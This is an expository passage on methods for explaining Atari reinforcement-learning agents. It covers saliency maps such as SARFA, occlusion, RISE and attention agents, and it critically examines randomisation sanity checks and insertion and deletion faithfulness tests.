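Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that these scores pick up effects unrelated to the chosen action. In their chess example, removing the white queen changes the value of every move by about the same amount. The blur and object-masking scores both mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move. Their method, SARFA, has two parts.

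The first part, specificity, asks whether the perturbation makes the chosen action a* less attractive relative to the others. The method turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and takes the drop for a*:

P(I, a) = exp(q(I, a)) / Σ_b exp(q(I, b))

Δp = P(I, a*) − P(I′, a*)

The second part, relevance, asks whether the perturbation reshuffles the remaining actions. The program leaves out a*, applies the softmax to the rest in both frames, and measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical. It then computes

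K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last line is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. Huber and colleagues' appendix gives K as the divergence itself. This is probably a misprint, because a perturbation that did not affect the other actions would then always score zero, the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended.

SARFA does not specify how to alter the frame. For Atari, Puri and colleagues used the blur and the trained agents from Greydanus and colleagues. Those agents have no Q-values, so Puri and colleagues presumably used the policy's logits instead. The evidence for combining SARFA's two parts with a harmonic mean comes from chess, where the resulting maps matched the pieces that human experts had marked as important better than maps from other combinations did. This agreement with experts is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they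 are faithful to the agent.

### Two patches, worked through

Suppose an agent has three actions with outputs (2, 1, 0), so it chooses the first. Perturbing patch A changes the outputs to (1, 1, 0), which lowers the softmax probability of the first action from 0.67 to 0.42. Perturbing patch B changes the outputs to (3, 2, 1), which leaves every probability the same because all the outputs rose by one.

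The table applies each scoring rule to these numbers. RISE and LIME also need the outputs with both patches hidden, which are (2, 2, 1) if we assume the two effects add. The RISE scores use each of the four combinations of hidden and visible patches once.

| Scoring rule | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Blur formula, raw outputs | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blur formula, probabilities | 0.05 | 0 |
| Occlusion or object masking | 1 | −1 |
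| RISE | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME | 1 | −1 |
| SARFA | 0.39 | 0 |

For SARFA, hiding patch A doesn't change the relative probabilities of the second and third actions, so D = 0 and K = 1. Since Δp is 0.243, the score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243 = 0.39. Patch B has Δp = 0, so it scores 0.

The blur formula ranks B first, even though B has no influence on the choice. How serious this is depends on what the agent outputs. A DQN outputs Q-values, and a rise in all of them means that the agent now considers the state better, so B's score of 1.5 correctly reflects its effect on the estimated state value. An actor-critic agent outputs logits, and adding one to every logit doesn't change what the agent does, so the 1.5 is an artefact. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. Applying the formula to probabilities removes the artefact and reverses the ranking.

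Occlusion ranks A first, but only because hiding B raised the outputs. If hiding B had lowered them all by one, B would have scored 1, level with A. In the Breakout frame from the first section, occlusion would mark the score display sixty times as strongly as the ball, although only hiding the ball changes the move. SARFA would give the display 0 and the ball about 0.03. Huber and colleagues report the same pattern in real maps, where the other methods regularly marked the in-game score but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

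But SARFA's second part, the relevance term, is open to doubt. Suppose that hiding a patch C changes the outputs to (2, 1, 3). The chosen action's output stays the same, so occlusion gives C a score of 0, while SARFA gives it 0.48, more than patch A. The relevance term is supposed to push such patches down, but it lowers C's score only from 0.59 to 0.48. It is also debatable whether such patches should be pushed down. If C holds an enemy that makes the third action dangerous, that enemy is arguably part of the reason the agent chose the first.

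### Attention built into the agent

Researchers can apply all the methods above to an agent after training. Another approach is to build a network that has to select parts of the frame as it plays, then display the parts it selects. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did this for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*.

1. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds a short list of numbers called a key and a longer one called a value (not the same as the value of a state). Both also encode the cell's position.
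2. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, produces four queries from its memory before it receives anything from the new frame.
3. Each query q is multiplied with the key K at every cell, giving the cell a raw score ãᵢⱼ = Σₗ qₗ Kᵢⱼₗ.
4. A softmax over all 540 cells turns the raw scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
5. The network adds up the values, weighted by attention, into an answer Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ. The second network receives only these answers, its own queries, and the previous action and reward.

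The attention map is the grid of weights Aᵢⱼ laid over the frame. It doesn't require choosing a perturbation, because the weights are part of the computation that produces the action. To check whether low weights have little effect on play, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and ran the agent on four games. Its scores did not get worse.

A map of this kind can also show locations the agent monitors while they are empty, which a map made by hiding pixels can't. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on spots on either side of its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one. Blurring an empty spot changes nothing, so a perturbation map would leave it dark.

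Attention weights show where the network read from, but not what effect the reading had. The agent may attend to an object and act exactly as it would have if the object were absent. Each cell in the attention map summarises a patch of the screen rather than a single pixel, and the recurrent layer lets information from neighbouring cells and earlier frames flow into it. A bright cell may therefore hold information about an object outside its patch.

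Mott and colleagues also pasted a fish into Seaquest frames at a point where the game never puts one. The agent attended to the fish, turned and fired at it, then fired again when the fish didn't disappear. They take this as evidence that attention influences the action directly. The test shows that the agent reacts to new objects, but an agent without attention might have fired too.

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) inserted a module between the convolutional layers and the rest of a standard network. The module multiplies the activations at each position by a learned positive weight. To draw the saliency map, they shaded the patch of the frame that feeds into each position, in proportion to that position's weight, and added up the shading where patches overlapped.

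This module restricts the network much less than Mott and colleagues' does. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and a position with a small weight can still matter if its activations are large. Nikulin and colleagues point out that the module can even learn to give every position the same weight, so the agent could play well while its map showed nothing. They also found a trade-off between sharp maps and good play. Their main version scored about as well as the standard network on most of the six games, but its maps were coarse. A version with smaller patches produced sharp maps but played worse, averaging 866 points on BeamRider instead of 6,634.

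Built-in attention explains only the agent that has it. A researcher with an ordinary DQN would have to train a new agent with attention. That agent may play differently, so she could not be sure its maps applied to the old one.

### Explaining an action, an estimate or a return

Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to one frame of Ms. Pac-Man, using an ordinary agent without attention. The policy map highlighted the area around Pac-Man, while the value map mostly highlighted the score. The maps barely overlap, but both can be correct, because the agent may need the nearby corridors to choose a direction and the score to estimate how well the game is going.

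*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things one might explain: the agent's behaviour, a prediction of its future reward, and the outcome, meaning the return it actually collects. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. The sign therefore explains the action but contributes nothing to the return. The distance printed on the sign can explain a prediction, since an observer can use it to estimate the length of the journey even if the car ignores it.

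They divide the credit with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. If v(C) is the result when only the inputs in the set C are known, input i receives

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages the difference that i makes.

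Hiding one input at a time can miss redundant inputs that this average would credit. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, in which any two parties together have a majority. If all three vote for a bill, removing any one party doesn't change the result, so occlusion would score each party 0, although each has a Shapley value of one third. An Atari agent's inputs could be redundant in the same way, for instance if it can judge its oxygen in Seaquest from either the meter or the blinking submarine. RISE and LIME are less prone to this problem because they hide several regions at once.

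Computing Shapley values requires choosing what replaces a hidden input. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the agent's behaviour over the states it visits that match the known inputs. In the road example, the sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Either item identifies the junction, so the arrow and distance get equal credit for the turn, even if the car's program uses only the arrow. Averaging over values chosen without regard to the known inputs would give the unused distance no credit, but it would also test the car on signs that don't exist. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first option. Its drawback for judging faithfulness is that the explanation can credit an input the network never uses.

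Under this division, SARFA and the policy blur map explain behaviour, and the value blur map explains a prediction. Occlusion on a DQN also explains a prediction, since it scores a Q-value, even if the researcher wanted to know about the move. None of these maps explains the outcome, because each is computed from the network's output after one altered frame, without continuing the game. In the Breakout example, hiding the score display would change the prediction but not the return, and hiding the ball would lower the return only if the paddle then missed.

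To map how parts of the screen affect outcomes in an Atari game, a researcher could save the game, hide one patch for a single decision, let the agent play on with a full view, and compare the points it collects with and without the patch hidden. Exact Shapley values would require repeating this for every combination of patches, which is far too many. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by training models to estimate the values for all three kinds of explanation.

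## Randomising the network to see whether the map changes

A saliency map can look sensible even if it reflects nothing the agent learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no neural network, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from some popular saliency methods. They proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. An edge detector would fail this check because its output doesn't depend on the weights.

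### The procedure

The network is randomised in stages, starting at the output. For one frame and one saliency method, the check runs as follows.

1. Draw the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Draw the map again for the same frame.
4. Measure how similar it is to the original map.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well and return to step 3, until every layer is random.

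The researcher repeats this for many frames and averages the similarity at each stage. A DQN with three convolutional layers, a layer of 512 units and an output layer has five stages. If the similarity stays high through the last stage, the map cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and got much the same results.

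A second check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps of networks trained on correct labels with those of networks trained on shuffled labels, using small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Atari agents have no labels to shuffle, so the closest equivalent would be to train an agent on scrambled rewards.

### Outlines from an untrained network

Of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested on image classifiers, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that produces crisp-looking maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. On a child's X-ray, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

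They used a very small network to show how an untrained network can produce a convincing outline. It slides one filter w of 3 by 3 weights over the image x, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest:

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area the nine values of a are all the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map, whatever the weights are.

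Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. If it does, Atari is an awkward case because its frames are mostly flat colour with a few sharp-edged objects. The gradient map of an untrained Breakout agent might well outline the ball, paddle and bricks, the same objects a viewer hopes to see.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used three measures, and later studies of Atari agents kept them.

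- **Spearman rank correlation** ranks the pixels of each map by importance and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** slides a small window over both maps and compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern inside it. Identical maps score 1.
- **The correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs)** divides each map into small cells, records which way the brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the records. It therefore compares the edges in the two maps.

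For two windows A and B, the SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

A similarity score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps score. Huber and colleagues therefore generated 100 pairs of random maps and chose settings that gave these pairs low scores. With SSIM windows of 7 pixels and HOG cells of 3 by 3 pixels, every average score was below 0.04. This rules out settings that give high scores to any pair of maps, but the baseline is lenient because random maps are pure noise. Real saliency maps contain smooth blobs or blocks, so two unrelated ones could score higher than two random maps.

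The result can also depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Integrated Gradients, a method that roughly multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

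### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues ran the check on DQN agents for two games that DQN plays very well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that it plays badly, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. They tested occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA on 1,000 states from each game. They compared each new map with both the original and an inverted copy of the original, and kept the higher similarity, so that a map that had only swapped its signs would not count as changed.

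Most of the methods passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods on image classifiers. This was to be expected, because perturbation methods score changes in the network's output, so their maps should depend at least partly on the weights. The results for individual layers are more informative. The blur method did poorly here because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

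The blur method differs from occlusion in how it alters the frame and how it scores the result, so Huber and colleagues changed these one at a time.

| Altered region | Score | Dependence on the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred circle (original method) | Squared changes, summed over all actions | Low |
| Black circle | Squared changes, summed over all actions | Low |
| Blurred circle | Signed change for the chosen action | Much higher |

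The scoring formula was therefore the cause. Some algebra suggests why. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 hidden units, plus a constant that cancels when we compare two frames. Let δ be the change in the hidden units when a region is blurred, and w_a the output weights for action a. The blur score is then

S = ½ Σₐ (w_a · δ)²

If the output weights are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score for m actions is

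E[S] = ½ m σ² ‖δ‖²

Even with a random output layer, the map roughly shows how strongly each region affects the hidden units, which are still trained. If the original map was bright in the same places, the two maps will look alike. The signed score for the chosen action, w_a · δ, averages zero over random weights and can be positive or negative for any region, so randomising the output layer scrambles its map. Painting the circle black changes δ but not the formula, which is consistent with the second row of the table.

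Huber and colleagues attribute the problem to the original formula counting all the actions, and present their result as the first computational evidence for a similar complaint by Puri and colleagues. But their fix also removed the squaring, which may cause part of the problem, because the squared score would still average ½σ²‖δ‖² with a single action. They did not test scoring the squared change for the chosen action alone, which would separate the two explanations.

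Either way, the blur method is a poor choice for explaining why an agent moved left rather than right, because the output layer turns the hidden units into a preference between actions. Its maps may still be a fair guide to which regions affect the hidden units.

LIME gave the other odd result, with low similarity on two measures but very high similarity on the HOG correlation. LIME uses the same superpixels at every stage of the check, so the borders between them stay in place when the scores change, and the HOG measure picks up borders. Huber and colleagues think this is a more likely reason for the high correlation than LIME ignoring the weights. One could check this by giving random scores to the same superpixels and measuring how similar the resulting maps are.

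### What a pass proves

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition for any explanation method. The ball-finding program imagined in the first section would fail it.

A wrong map can easily pass this check. Flipping a perfectly faithful map of a Breakout agent from left to right makes it point to the wrong side of the screen, but the flipped map changes just as much as the original when the weights become random, so it gets the same result. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to find methods that do not work at all, and they did not tune their saliency methods to do well on it.

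A method that produced new random noise every time would pass even more easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that if two maps are unrelated, their covariance σ_AB is zero and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero. The noise would thus get one of the best possible scores. They suspect that gradient maps benefit from this, since gradients in deep networks are noisy. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient when they randomised the network, but clearly better when they hid parts of the image and compared the map with the change in the output. They conclude that the check should not be used to rank methods.

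On Atari, this objection affects RISE and LIME more than the other methods. RISE uses random masks and LIME uses random combinations of superpixels, so two maps of the same agent can differ by chance, and that difference would look like sensitivity to the weights. A researcher could rule this out by drawing the map twice for the unchanged agent, with new random masks or combinations each time, and checking the similarity, which should be close to 1. Occlusion, the blur method and SARFA with blurred or black circles have no such randomness.

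### When failing is not a fault

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same in the early stages of the check, when only the top layers are random. The network then computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained part and g the random part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. When they randomised every layer of an image classifier above the twelfth, maps from one method still marked faces and hats and ignored grass and the surface of a lake.

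This argument applies to the blur method, whose maps changed little while the hidden units were still trained, so some similarity at that stage is not a defect. But the other methods were applied to the same agents with the same trained hidden units, and their maps changed more, so the argument does not justify the blur method's result if the aim is to explain the choice of action. Binder and colleagues make a further argument about networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, but a standard DQN has no such connections.

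Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used for the check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct map would highlight it for both. The maps would then be similar because of the task, not the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on this task, marking the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The evidence is a set of example images, but the researchers knew the right answer because they had designed the task.

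An Atari frame resembles both kinds of image. It contains several objects, so training can shift a map from one object to another. It also has a large empty background, where painting black over black doesn't change the output of any network, trained or random. This makes the maps from the two networks more alike and the check harder to pass. Yona and Greenfeld's objection therefore gives no reason to doubt the methods that passed on Atari, but it is a reason to be careful about rejecting a method that fails on a single game.

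None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the network it explains. Yona and Greenfeld worry that when the tasks are chosen well, the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, runs the layer-by-layer version on a new image classifier and reports the rank correlation.

### Random baselines for learned features

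The same control works for the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a second language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature, then used it to judge where in other text the feature was active. The descriptions were scored by how often these judgements were right.

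In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. When the researchers fed a trained network noise instead of words, the score was near chance, so the scores were not high for everything. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

The features themselves did differ. Each feature from a random network tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, whatever its layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of text in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity across words, which is low when one word accounts for most of the activity. They suggest that text is already sparse, in that any given word is rare, and that a random network preserves or even increases this sparsity.

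It is unclear how far this applies to games. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that in chess a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a word is. In Atari games, a random filter can respond to an object as simple as the ball, but detecting that the ball is about to pass the paddle probably requires training.

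*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction during training. These dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did as well in a test that edits one fact while leaving related facts alone. However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With the directions completely fixed, the score on the editing test fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The result is more damaging for a test that predicts a concept from a single feature, where dictionaries with completely fixed directions matched trained ones at 0.70, because some of the tens of thousands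 of random features will match a concept by chance.

They also tried artificial data built from 3,200 known features, which provided the ground truth that real networks lack. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of a language model from different random starts, shared only 30% of their features.

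Suppose a unit in an untrained Breakout agent responds most strongly to patches that show the ball. The label "ball" may accurately describe when the unit is active, because a bright dot on black would excite many random filters. But the untrained agent cannot have learned this response, so finding a similar unit in the trained agent is no evidence that training produced it. The trained agent might still rely on such a unit, since training can build on features already present in the random network.

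Researchers can run this comparison with the untrained agents in the Atari Model Zoo. The submarine unit that Such and colleagues describe is an obvious candidate. If the same unit in the untrained Ape-X agent already picked out submarines, its patches would reflect how Seaquest looks more than what the agent learned.

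## Hiding and restoring pixels to test a saliency map

Hiding or restoring the highest-ranked pixels in a saliency map tests whether the map is bright in the right places. The randomisation check does not test this, so it cannot distinguish a correct map from the same map flipped left to right.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a saliency method of the same name and two versions of this test for image classifiers. A deletion test starts with the full image and hides its pixels step by step, beginning with those the map ranks highest. An insertion test starts with a fully hidden image and restores the pixels in the same order. After each step, the researcher records the network's output for the class it chose when shown the full image.

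The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of these outputs. If yₖ is the output after k of n equal steps, then

AUC = (1/n) (y₀/2 + y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁ + yₙ/2)

which is roughly the average height of the curve. A good map makes the output fall quickly under deletion, for a low area, and rise quickly under insertion, for a high area.

Suppose we cut a Breakout frame into five equal patches, containing the ball, the paddle, the bricks, the score display and empty background. The outputs below are invented Q-values, each divided by the Q-value of the full frame.

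| Order of restoring | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good map: ball, paddle, bricks, score, background | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Random map: background, score, ball, bricks, paddle | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The average area over all possible orders is 0.50, so a map must score clearly above that to be better than guessing. The effects of the patches add up here, so deletion would give the mirror image, with an area of 0.30 for the good map. In a real network the patches interact, so the two tests can disagree.

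Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not involve human judgement. The usual test checks whether a saliency map highlights the object that a person labelled. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map will highlight the grass and fail that test, but it should do well on the deletion test.

### Insertion scores on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the insertion test on the same four DQN agents and 1,000 states per game as in their randomisation check. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Starting from a fully hidden frame, they restored 84 of its 7,056 pixels at each step.

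They hid pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise, and measured two outputs. The first was the Q-value of the action the agent had chosen for the full frame, divided by that action's Q-value on the full frame. The second was the action's advantage, undivided. As a baseline, they scored maps of random numbers.

The table shows means and standard deviations for Ms. Pac-Man. The grey and blurred versions come from a later run in which Huber and colleagues changed only how the two methods alter the frame to make the map.

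| Pixels hidden with, output | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Q-value | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.32 ± 0.2 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 0.62 ± 1.3 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Black, advantage | 1.23 ± 1.6 | −0.13 ± 0.3 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.23 ± 0.4 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Noise, Q-value | 0.54 ± 1.3 | 2.98 ± 3.5 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | 1.00 ± 2.2 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
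| Noise, advantage | −0.52 ± 1.2 | 0.44 ± 1.8 | −0.74 ± 1.3 | 1.12 ± 1.0 | −0.01 ± 1.1 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

When the test hid pixels with black, occlusion scored far above the random maps on the Q-value, and SARFA did so on the advantage, but both scored below the random maps when the test used noise. Changing occlusion's patches from black to grey, or SARFA's circles from black to blurred, largely reversed these results. Occlusion with grey patches had the best Q-value scores on Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test used noise, but it scored below the random maps on Ms. Pac-Man when the test used black.

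For advantage with noise, the random maps scored higher than every method in the main comparison on Frostbite (0.40 against at most 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against at most 0.87). The standard deviations were about 1.2 for Frostbite and 4.2 for Space Invaders. Even if the 1,000 states were independent, the Space Invaders averages would be uncertain by about 0.13, so these results show only that no method did detectably better than guessing. Results were somewhat better in the later run, where blurred SARFA reached 0.73 on Frostbite and grey occlusion reached 1.04 on Space Invaders.

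The differences with black are much larger than this uncertainty, although successive frames are similar and so amount to fewer than 1,000 independent observations. The most consistent result is SARFA's on advantage with black, where it beat the random maps on all four games and every other method on three. On Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures, but the standard deviations were also the largest, up to 9.7.

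### Why the scores depend on the set-up

A map made with black patches ranks pixels by the effect of turning them black, and an insertion test with black measures nearly the same thing. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one kind of perturbation. Grey probably gives similar results to noise because random brightness values average out to grey over the area of a filter. The researchers had expected blurring to depend less on the choice of colour, but maps made by blurring also did well in tests with noise and poorly in tests with black.

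The hidden frames are also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued a fully hidden frame more highly than the real one. They therefore could not make scores comparable by rescaling every curve to start at 0 and end at 1, because this turns the curve upside down in those cases. With this rescaling, the standard deviation for the advantage reached 165 in one test.

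They chose the normalisation that gave the lowest standard deviation, so they divided the Q-values by their original values and left the advantage unchanged. This is a weak criterion because the Q-values on Ms. Pac-Man ranged from about 1 to about 50, and dividing them by their original values shrinks that spread whether or not the measurement becomes more reliable.

The division also reveals a problem with the highest scores. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an area of 3.08 means the partly restored frames had, on average, about three times the value of the real frame. The best areas were 5.65 on Frostbite and 7.48 on Breakout. States with a very small original Q-value may partly explain these high scores, but the curves clearly rose well above the agent's normal output.

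We should expect this from occlusion's signed score. Hiding a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man probably raises the Q-value, so occlusion ranks the ghost last and the test restores it last. For most of the test, the agent therefore sees the maze's rewards but not its dangers. The high area under the curve shows that the map found the pixels that raise the agent's estimate, but the ghost may matter just as much to the agent's choice of move. Scoring how close the output comes to its original value, instead of how high it goes, would avoid rewarding a map for ranking the ghost last.

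The best method also depends on the output being explained, because a Q-value includes the value of the state. Huber and colleagues judge that SARFA suits questions about the choice of action, while occlusion and RISE suit questions about the value of the state. This difference comes from the agent, so it would remain even if researchers found an ideal way to hide pixels.

### Choosing between deletion and insertion

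Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed that the way pixels are hidden affects the result. If the restored part of a photograph forms an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. When deleting pixels, they replaced them with a constant colour, because classifiers could often infer the contents of small blurred patches from their surroundings.

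Later work on photographs questions the preference for insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its first steps, which influence the score most, stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument. In its insertion tests, a random baseline beat occlusion in three of four comparisons, for example by 0.233 to 0.154, so such results also occur outside games.

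Insertion may also favour broad maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* explains that a spread-out map restores secondary information sooner, and suggests that this is why RISE does so well on the test. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a similar tendency and does not rank methods by insertion alone.

A random map restores isolated pixels all over the frame, so the agent sees a little of every object. A saliency map with one bright blob restores one object completely and leaves the rest hidden. Researchers could separate the effects of a map's shape and content by using a control with the same shape, such as the agent's map for a different frame or an untrained agent's map.

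Huber and colleagues' objection to deletion still holds, because a method that hides pixels has an advantage in a test that hides pixels. But their results show that this advantage remains with insertion when the colours match. Running both tests would at least show whether a method's rank depends on the choice of test.

### Tuning the maps on the test

Perturbation methods have settings such as the size of the patch or the number of masks. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations and scored each on the insertion test itself, averaging the black and noise scores and giving the Q-value and the advantage equal weight. They chose the highest-scoring combination that needed no more than about three seconds per map.

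Tuning every method on the same score was meant as an alternative to the common practice of adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable. Maps that look reasonable may not match the agent's reasoning, which is a good argument against tuning by eye. Using the same score for every method also makes it less likely that one loses only because of poor settings. But the final scores then show how well each method can be made to do on this test, and are not independent evidence of faithfulness.

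The tuning used ten states from the same recorded play as the final evaluation. Huber and colleagues say reinforcement learning has no separate test set, although they could have recorded another playthrough. The overlap is small, and the ten states appear to come from Ms. Pac-Man alone, so the other three games test whether the settings carry over.

The blur method had only ten possible settings to search, while RISE had roughly two thousand. The time limit also lowered SARFA's score much more than RISE's. On the combined tuning score, SARFA reached 7.03 with circles of radius 1, but these took 12 seconds per map, and the version used in the comparison scored only 1.46. RISE dropped from 3.21 to 2.66. Researchers who can wait longer for a map might therefore find a different ranking.

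*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks the parts of an image by directly optimising the insertion and deletion curves, so a high score on those curves shows that the optimisation worked. The paper also measures how its maps respond to irrelevant noise and to random changes in the network, which the optimisation did not target.

### How consistent the scores are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether the scores used to judge saliency maps give consistent results, as any valid score must. Without ground truth, they could not check whether the scores measure faithfulness. They scored maps for 10,000 small colour photographs, using one classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

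The ranking of the methods changed with the colour used to hide the pixels. When Tomsett and colleagues hid the most important pixels first, a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness did best with the average colour, and a method based on Shapley values did best with random colours. When they hid the least important pixels first, which should barely change the output if the map is good, the order reversed and the edge detector was among the best.

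An edge detector ranks flat areas lowest, and painting over a flat area removes little information. Because an Atari frame is mostly flat colour, an edge detector might do as well as a saliency map when pixels are hidden, so it is a useful control alongside random maps.

They also asked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha measures this as

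α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The average over many images can therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

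Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from a single model and task, and show only that such scores can be unreliable. They recommend using several scores and investigating why they differ. Huber and colleagues did this with their four versions but did not report how consistently each version ranked the methods from state to state. That consistency would be more useful than the average to someone trying to explain one move in one game.

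### Retraining on the altered images

When hiding pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the cause may be the lost information or the strange appearance of the altered image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separate these causes with a test called ROAR, described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR hides the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does much worse, the hidden pixels contained information that the others could not replace.

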